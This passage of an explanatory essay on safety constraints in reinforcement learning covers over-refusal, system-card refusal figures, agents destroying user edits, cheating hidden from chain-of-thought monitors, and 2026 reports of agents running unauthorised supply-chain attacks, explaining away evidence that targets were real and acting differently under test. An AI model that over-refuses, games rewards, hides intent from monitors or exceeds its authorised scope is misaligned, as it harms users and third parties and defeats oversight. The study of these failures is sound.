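Safe RLHF aims to keep the average cost within the limit but gives no assurance about how likely the finished model is to meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that assurance. For example, a developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts and find an average cost of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 2, against a limit of zero. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is just above zero, so the true average might exceed the limit. The same results on 2,000 prompts would lower the upper end to about −0.03, and the model would pass. The assurance applies only to the cost model's scores on prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model fails to detect.

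Other methods are designed to use less memory and computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF needs a lot of both because it has to train three models (reward, cost and language). SafeDPO, a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues, optimises for the same safety constraint by supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning loop.

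*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. This removes the oscillation caused by an adjustable multiplier, but designers must again work out how large the penalty needs to be.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model is generating text, without changing its weights. A developer could make the system stricter without retraining it. But the method does not train the underlying model to avoid harm, so anyone who runs the model without the added step gets the original behaviour. The game-playing agents of Zabounidis and colleagues had the same weakness when they ran without the mask that blocked invalid actions.

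Researchers still use the scoring models from 2023. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model with 70 million parameters, using the final reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released, each about a hundred times larger. That cost model classified 86% of test answers correctly. A newer algorithm can keep the average cost score within a limit more reliably, but it still doesn't penalize harmful answers that the 2023 model classifies as harmless. The 2026 paper also caps the multiplier, which keeps training stable but limits how heavily harm is weighted, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

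### Over-refusal

A car with a very large collision penalty may learn to stay parked. Similarly, if the penalty for harm is too large, a language model starts to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program. A full answer earns a reward of 5 and a refusal earns 0. The cost model assigns the refusal a cost of −3, where a negative cost means safe. It assigns the full answer a cost of −1 if it interprets the question correctly, or +1 if it misinterprets the word "kill". The table shows the reward minus λ times the cost.

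| λ | Full answer, rated safe | Full answer, wrongly rated harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 9 |

At λ = 2, the model refuses only if the cost model has made a mistake. At λ = 3, it refuses even when the cost model correctly rates the answer as safe, because a refusal is rated safer still and the formula adds reward for the difference. If the formula subtracted only costs above zero, the answer rated safe would get a reward of 5 at every λ, and only the cost model's mistakes would cause refusals.

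An adjustable multiplier helps because it falls once the average cost is within the limit. Dai and colleagues report that by the third round, their training mostly maintained harmlessness rather than increasing it. But the same multiplier applies to every prompt. If many of the training prompts are attempts to provoke harm, they can keep the multiplier high enough that the model refuses ordinary questions too. Over-refusal therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as the limit.

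Developers' safety figures often measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but not whether it also refuses legitimate ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on a programming model, the model refused every malware request in a test set written by policy experts. A model that refused all programming requests would also get a perfect score. OpenAI says it trained the model to handle requests with both legitimate and harmful uses "without excessive refusal or hedging", but the refusal score doesn't measure whether this worked.

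A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that the programming version of GPT-5.2 complied with OpenAI's policy 92.1% of the time on cybersecurity requests from real use, compared with 86.6% for the general GPT-5.1 model and 96.6% for the general GPT-5.2. OpenAI found almost no loss of helpfulness on harmless cybersecurity requests, and a small loss on high-risk ones that could be used for either defence or attack.

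Refusal rates can also change sharply from one model to the next. On a test of practical biology knowledge, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the share of questions that each model refused or answered only in a limited way:

| Model | Refused or limited answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.3% |

The questions concern skills relevant to making biological weapons, so a refusal isn't necessarily a mistake. But the refusals made GPT-5.2-Thinking look less knowledgeable than it was. When OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, it counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model.

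### Training coding agents not to destroy data

An agent that runs commands can do harm without writing anything offensive. If a user asks it to clean a folder, it may delete files the user wanted to keep. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works by default in a sandbox that keeps it from changing files outside the user's project. The sandbox doesn't protect files inside the project, because Codex has to edit them to do its job.

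OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the model was working. An agent that finds a file different from what it expects can restore its own version and erase the user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

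OpenAI describes this as positive reinforcement rather than a penalty. As in the red light example, a bonus can create the same difference in reward between the two choices as a penalty. The agent can't seek out chances to earn this bonus, because the simulated user decides when to make an edit.

To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI describes the training with a simulated user only for the last two models in the table.

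| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |

The scores improve, but they come from different models, which differ in ways besides this training that could also make them more careful. The training's contribution is therefore unknown. If the score is the share of test cases that a model handled safely, GPT-5.2-Codex still failed about one case in four.

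The training also rewarded a narrow behaviour, keeping a user's recent edits. Whether the agent avoids other losses, such as deleting a folder that nobody had touched for a year, depends on how well that lesson carries over. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used the same training and added instructions telling the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before going on, which leaves the decision to the user when the agent is least sure what they want.

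### Penalising what a model writes while it thinks

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have another model read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers.

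Penalizing a language model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and lowered its reward when a monitor detected in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. The penalty prevented some of the cheating, and the monitor flagged less and less of the reasoning, but most of the cheating continued without any sign of it in the text.

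This is the same evasion as with any imperfect detector, but it does more damage because the penalty also makes the evidence of cheating unreliable. Before the penalty, the developers could read about the cheating and correct its cause, perhaps by repairing a badly written test. Afterwards, the model cheats less often, but the developers can no longer tell when it does.

OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to an announcement in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI calls preserving its ability to monitor this reasoning a core research goal.

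Developers who try not to penalise an agent's chain of thought can still do so by accident. Many rewards come from graders, which are language models that read a record of the agent's work and score it. If the record includes the chain of thought, a grader may give a low score because of something in the reasoning. OpenAI found that this had happened to a limited extent while training some released models. It corrected the reward calculations and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

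Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised removes one incentive to hide things, but it doesn't make monitoring reliable. Models of the Astra class could sometimes evade a monitor when testers instructed them to. OpenAI found no sign that the models hid secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

### Agents that exceed their authorised scope

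Refusal training deals with harm that a user asks for. An agent can also do harm that nobody requested, and OpenAI lists unauthorised actions by the model as a separate risk from misuse by criminals. Several results from 2026 show that trained agents still take unauthorised actions.

In September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise's permitted scope. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

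Part of this difference may reflect skill, because a model can't complete such an attack unless it is capable enough. But AISI also found more unauthorised activity of other kinds, such as creating false identities to deceive software developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

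AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so the figures don't show how often the released product would carry them out. The model may also have noticed that the exercise was a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked the other way round. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both sets of results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. A model can learn to respect limits in one type of exercise and still break them in another. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that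 observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

#### When the targets were real

Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems four times during security exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

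Anthropic then reran parts of the exercises with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, went ahead much less often when the text contained clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clearer evidence that the systems were real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge the possible harm more often, but had little effect on its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

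These two failures would need different remedies. Opus 4.7 apparently did not recognise that its action was forbidden, and a larger penalty would not deter an agent that thinks the penalty doesn't apply. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was possible and carried on. A larger penalty might change that, but it might also teach the model to find better reasons for believing a situation is simulated. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

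In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the original behaviour, but it found that adding more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning reduced the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence on a test the models had not trained on. This is the most direct evidence here that training can reduce the problem, though it concerns the models' reasoning, and Anthropic says only that it may explain the improvement.

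AISI had a similar accident. While comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, it found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during that work.

#### What this means for penalties

To measure a penalty's effect, developers would have to train the same model with and without it and give both versions the same test. The comparisons above are between different models, so they can't show whether a larger penalty for leaving the authorised scope would have prevented the attacks. They do show that the training these models received, whatever its mix of rewards and penalties, was not enough on its own to prevent them.

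Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. An Italian news report, Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, links the decision to doubts that existing protections would be enough for future models.

AISI has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The test measured the models' skill rather than their restraint, because they had permission to attack the network and their safeguards were off.

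A penalty can stop deterring an agent as the agent becomes more skilled. Suppose that in training, an agent earns 10 points for a successful unauthorised attack and loses 5 points for every attempt, successful or not. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time loses an average of 4 points per attempt, so it learns to stay within its scope. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gains an average of 4 points per attempt, so developers who reuse the same penalty would be training it to attack.

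## Why are rare disasters hard to train and test against?

The cabinet robot breaks a glass on one trip in five, so a few dozen trips are enough to tell whether a penalty is working. Serious accidents are far rarer. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives one accident in a billion manoeuvres as an example target for a self-driving car. At that rate, the agent almost never receives the penalty for an accident during training, and engineers testing the finished car almost never see it fail.

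### Why a large penalty makes training noisy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car that is learning to overtake. An episode without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes, and an episode with an accident has a return of −r. An accident probability of p deters the car only if p·r exceeds what it gains by driving recklessly. To hold the accident probability to p, the designer therefore needs a penalty far above 1/p. For p = 0.001, r = 2,000 is roughly enough to outweigh the largest possible gain, from −1 to 1.

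This penalty makes returns vary enormously from one episode to the next. The variance of the return R is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone add p·r² to the average square, and the average return is never further from zero than p·r + (1 − p). This gives

Var(R) ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)²

With p = 0.001 and r = 2,000, the right-hand side is 4,000 − 9 = 3,991, so the variance is very close to p·r². Without accidents, the variance could not exceed 1.

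The standard error of an average over n episodes is √(variance/n). To reduce it to 0.1, a designer needs 4,000/0.01 = 400,000 episodes, compared with at most 100 if there were no accidents. If r stays at 2/p, the required number grows in proportion to 1/p, reaching 400 billion when one episode in a billion has an accident. These episodes are needed just to estimate how good one policy is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that training needs the gradient, which shows how to change the network's weights to improve the return, and that this is even harder to estimate.

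Training normally uses much smaller batches. The table shows a batch of 1,000 episodes with an accident probability of 0.001. At that probability, accidents should lower the average return by 2.

| Accidents in the batch | Chance | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | −2 |
| 2 | 18% | −4 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −6 or worse |

In more than a third of batches, the penalty has no effect, so a policy that overtakes recklessly looks better than a careful one. In about a quarter, the penalty counts at least twice as much as it should.

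If each episode has a probability p of ending in an accident, an agent has to run 1/p episodes on average to have one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as the minimum number of episodes needed by any algorithm that learns by maximising expected return. In their merging task, an episode lasts about 25 seconds, so at one accident in a billion episodes, the car would drive for almost 800 years on average before its first accident.

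A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, a typical return for the situation, so that the agent learns from how much better or worse than usual an episode went. If ordinary returns average zero, the average return here is about −2. Subtracting it changes an accident's return from −2,000 to −1,998, and the average squared return falls only from about 4,000 to 3,996. A more detailed baseline could be lower in situations where an accident is likely, but the agent would have to learn it from the same few accidents, so the baseline would be noisy instead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore place hard safety limits outside the learned policy.

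### Can a designer get more out of each episode?

Their lower limit assumes that the agent learns about accidents only by having them, and that they happen at their natural rate. Designers can relax these assumptions in several ways.

A simulator makes episodes harmless and easier to run but doesn't reduce the number required. At 25 seconds each, 400 billion episodes amount to about 317,000 years of driving. Ten thousand copies of a simulator, each running ten times faster than real time, would take just over three years to evaluate one policy, and training changes the policy constantly. The simulator must also include whatever causes the accidents. If something the programmers left out causes one crash per 100 million manoeuvres in real cars, a simulated rate of one per billion is too low by a factor of more than ten.

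Another option is to penalize events that tend to come before an accident, such as following too closely. If these happen in one episode in 100, 10,000 episodes contain about 100 examples, even if none ends in a crash. Huang and colleagues compared an agent trained with scores for how dangerous each scene looked with one whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. By the end of training, the collision-only agent barely moved, averaging 14 metres per episode, while the agent with danger scores averaged 1,347 metres.

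With the danger scores, the car learned to drive, but not safely enough for a real road. It still collided in 19% of episodes and had 1.61 collisions per kilometre, about twice as many as the best of the other methods, at 0.81. These results come from three training runs per method in a simulator, so they can't measure the effect on accidents that occur once in a million episodes. A dense signal also helps only with accidents that give some warning, because it doesn't add examples of sudden events, such as a tyre failure, to the training data.

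Importance sampling changes how often dangerous situations occur in training and then corrects for the change. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1% of episodes and one in ten cut-ins leads to an accident, so p is again 0.001. The designer includes a cut-in in half of the simulated episodes and gives each episode with a cut-in a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which keeps the average correct. One episode in 20 now ends in an accident, and each accident counts as 2,000 × 0.02 = 40. The variance falls from about 4,000 to about 80, so 8,000 episodes are as informative as 400,000 were before.

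To get this saving, the designer has to know where accidents come from. Suppose one accident in ten happens without a cut-in, for a reason the designer overlooked. Such accidents now occur only once in about 20,000 simulated episodes, and each has a weight of 1.98, which raises the variance to about 860. About two-thirds of all samples of 8,000 episodes would contain none of them, so the designer would probably get an estimate that looks precise but leaves them out. Once training has eliminated the cut-in accidents, only the overlooked kind remains.

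### Training on the worst outcomes

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have rare disasters, so a designer may prefer to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over only the worst outcomes. The table shows two delivery policies, each with ten equally likely outcomes.

| Policy | Cost of each outcome | Average | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
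| Erratic | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 80 | 10 | 43.5 |

Both policies meet a limit of 10 on average cost. The last column is the CVaR for the worst 20%, and a limit of 20 on that number would rule out the erratic policy.

An algorithm can calculate CVaR without sorting the outcomes. If C is the cost and α is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, then

CVaR = the lowest value, over all t, of t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α

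For the erratic policy, t = 7 gives the lowest value. Only the outcome of 80 exceeds 7, by 73, so the average excess is 7.3. Dividing by 0.2 and adding 7 gives 43.5.

CVaR needs more data because its formula divides by α. With α = 0.05, the formula multiplies every excess cost by 20, along with the noise. Only 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 fall in the worst 5%, and the other 950 provide little information about how to improve the worst ones.

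CVaR can also obscure a very rare disaster. If the disaster happens once in a million episodes and α is 5%, it is only one of the 50,000 episodes being averaged, so the result mostly reflects ordinary bad trips. To focus on the disaster, the designer would have to reduce α to about one in a million, and a million episodes would then provide only about one useful example.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to average costs because averaging spreads the danger of one moment over a whole trip, while a collision takes a single time step. They instead measure how fast the chance of having stayed safe shrinks over time, much as Jang and colleagues did for the robot that poured almonds. An emergency controller tries to keep that chance as high as possible, even if the ordinary controller takes the most dangerous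 action available. Under this measure, good performance elsewhere can't make up for leaving the safe states. However, the agent has to estimate the rate from experience, and if it leaves the safe states only once in a million steps, it has very few examples to learn from.

### How many clean tests are enough?

After training, engineers have to check how often the policy fails. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

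(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p means n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.001, the engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For p = 10⁻⁹, they need about 3 billion, which would take almost 2,400 years at 25 seconds per manoeuvre. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7/p trials in total.

The test also rejects many policies that are safe enough. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted rate, gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

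### What driverless cars have shown

People in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. By the 3/p rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

It takes far longer to show that the fleet is slightly safer than human drivers. The same hundred cars would need 250 years to drive 5.5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and 44 with a fleet that is 20% safer. The standard deviation of a count of 44 is between 6 and 7, so a difference of 11 is only just enough for 95% confidence.

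Kalra and Paddock (2016) found in *Driving to safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

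Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven 200 times as far. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US cities by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

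The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million miles of Waymo driving and counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

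The next table converts these rates into approximate numbers of events. The serious-injury figures come from an earlier Waymo release, which reported 47 fewer such crashes over 221 million miles, a 94% reduction. The expected number of deaths is based on the national rate above.

| Event | Miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to police | 50 million | 203 | 64 |
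| Crash with serious injury or death | 221 million | 50 | 3 |
| Death | 271 million | 3 | at least 1 |

The first row is strong evidence of a difference, because a drop from 203 crashes to 64 would rarely happen by chance. The second is also persuasive, because a count of 3 is consistent with a true average of about 1 to 9, so the reduction is probably between 82% and 98%.

For deaths, even the greatly increased mileage is too small. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the one death in federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit him. If there were no other deaths and we exclude this one because Waymo's car did not cause it, the fleet has still driven slightly less than the 300 million miles it needs. If we include it, the requirement rises to about 470 million.

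The comparisons with human drivers have limits too. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Infobae cites critics who say the comparison may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because it sets new cars full of expensive sensors against average traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers. The figures also describe a complete vehicle, so they can't show how much any part of its training contributed.

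Test mileage is only one source of confidence in a car's safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. Developers take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, and a better calculation would estimate how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

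For example, suppose engineers have good reason to put a 90% chance on a failure rate of 0.0001 and a 10% chance on one of 0.01. After only 300 trials without a failure, the chance that the lower rate is correct rises to 99.4%. Whether so few trials are enough depends on the engineers' reasons for their starting figures. If the true rate might also be 0.002, a value they never considered, 300 trials without a failure do little to rule it out.

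### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some methods estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. Multilevel splitting expresses that probability as a product of larger ones that are easier to measure. An engineer might simulate 1,000 drives and keep the 100 in which the car came closest to a collision. The engineer then copies those drives to get back to 1,000, varies each copy at random while keeping it at least as dangerous as the least dangerous of the 100, and selects the most dangerous 100 again. If the ninth selection leaves only collisions, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This takes nine rounds of 1,000 drives, plus the work of varying the copies, while ordinary sampling would need about a billion drives to find one collision. Multilevel splitting works well when danger builds up gradually, but if a fault causes a crash without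 any near miss, there is nothing to select in the earlier rounds.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted this idea to small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be a model's top prediction for the next token, in cases where the probability of this was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over input texts often found no text that triggered them, so it wrongly estimated their probability as zero.

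Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the numbers inside the network instead of the text, selecting the internal states that came closest to producing the token. On a measure that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic risks might prefer overestimates.

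Their method relies on a statistical model of which internal states are typical, and the estimate is biased if that model is wrong. The researchers could check their estimates because they had reference values for the true probabilities, which the developers who most need such an estimate would not have. A single token in a small model is also much simpler than a harmful action, which a model can carry out in many ways.

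#### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare behaviour in full-sized chat models. A model may give no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 questions but still give some after release, when it receives billions. A question that it refused in the test might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test question and extrapolate from the highest values.

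They write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

log(−log Q(n)) falls in a straight line as log n rises

They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test. In the invented example in the next table, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78.

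| Questions | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who saw no harmful answers to the first 1,000 questions would learn that at least one question in a much larger set would probably produce harmful answers quite often.

To test their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations they tried, including some that used only 100 questions to make the forecast, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the ten with the highest risk.

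The errors could still be large. The average forecast over those combinations was wrong by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Each line is fitted to only ten values, so a different sample of questions can change its slope considerably.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one question would produce the harmful content in more than half of its answers. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often instructions to a model would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only in multiple-choice questions. None of their forecasts covered more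 than about 1,000 times as many questions as the test. All the questions also came from the same source as the test questions, whereas real users keep changing what they ask and attackers adapt to what works.

### When the statistics stop applying

All these calculations assume that the test is a fair sample of what the same system will do later. The mailing-list contributor calls this assumption "invariance of everything". Even in this best case, where nothing changes, some evidence is inadequate.

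Trials are often not independent. If engineers test 100 road layouts 30 times each and the result depends almost entirely on the layout, they have 100 independent trials, not 3,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3% instead of 0.1%. Cars in a fleet also share their software, so one unusual situation can cause several failures at once. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone.

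Distribution shift can raise the failure rate without any change to the system. Suppose a car mishandles one closed lane in ten, but meets a closed lane on only one trip in 10,000. It fails once in 100,000 trips. On roads where one trip in 100 has a closed lane, the same car fails once in 1,000 trips. If no situation becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. This bound doesn't apply when the new conditions include a situation that never occurred in testing.

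In November 2026, California suspended Waymo's driverless service on freeways after what the state called "recurring incursions" into restricted areas, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. AutoSpies counts 11 incidents in closed lanes in October and November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The incidents are consistent with Waymo's low crash rate, which Waymo compares with that of human drivers on surface streets, not freeways, but they show that its surface-street record is weak evidence of how its cars handle freeway closures.

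Retraining creates a similar problem. A clean record applies only to the policy that was tested, because correcting one failure can change what a network does in other situations. In September, Waymo began updating its software after one of its cars lost sight of a police officer who had signalled it to stop, and drove into another vehicle. The new version may well be safer, but all of the 271 million miles were driven before that update, so they can't prove that it is.

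Repeated testing can also produce a clean record by luck. Suppose developers train 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 0.001, and give each one 3,000 trials. Each policy has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the developers release that policy and report only its test, they will appear to have 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.001, even though it is no better than the others.

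Language models are also hard to test because, unlike most cars, they may behave differently when they detect a test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's exercises. Suppose a model detects 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves one time in ten when it detects no test. It will fail about one test in 1,000, but if it never mistakes real use for a test, it will fail one time in ten in real use. Running more of the same tests would only measure the one-in-1,000 rate more precisely.

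## What can be proved about a neural network's safety?

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for claims about the best possible policy, about the network that training produced, and about a complete machine operating in the world. The table gives an example of each for the cabinet robot.

| Subject of the claim | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy | With a penalty above 10 per glass, the best policy takes the long route | Training stops short of the best policy |
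| The trained network | For every reading that means "start square", this network's output is "up" | A faulty sensor gives a different reading |
| The whole system | This robot breaks a glass on fewer than one trip in a million in this building | Somebody moves the cabinet |

The theorems on penalty size apply only to the optimal policy. Suppose that after training with a penalty of 20, the robot still takes the short route on one trip in ten. Its average return is 4.8, against 5 for the best policy, so training looks almost finished, but the robot still breaks a glass about once in 50 trips. If the penalty is p and the robot's return is within ε of the best, it takes the short route on at most a share ε/(0.2p − 2) of its trips. With ε = 0.2, raising the penalty from 20 to 1,000 lowers that limit from 10% to 0.1%. For a real network, a designer can't calculate ε without knowing the best possible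 return, and a very large penalty makes it harder for training to get close to that return. To prove anything about the trained network, somebody has to analyse its weights.

### Checking a whole set of inputs at once

Network verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a possibly infinite set, whereas a test runs the network on only one input. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid hitting another. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and gives five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier either proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

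Most of this work deals with networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which neurons were on and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could find its highest output quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which could in principle be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, and one of the test sets in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, does this deliberately. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, the formula

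1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

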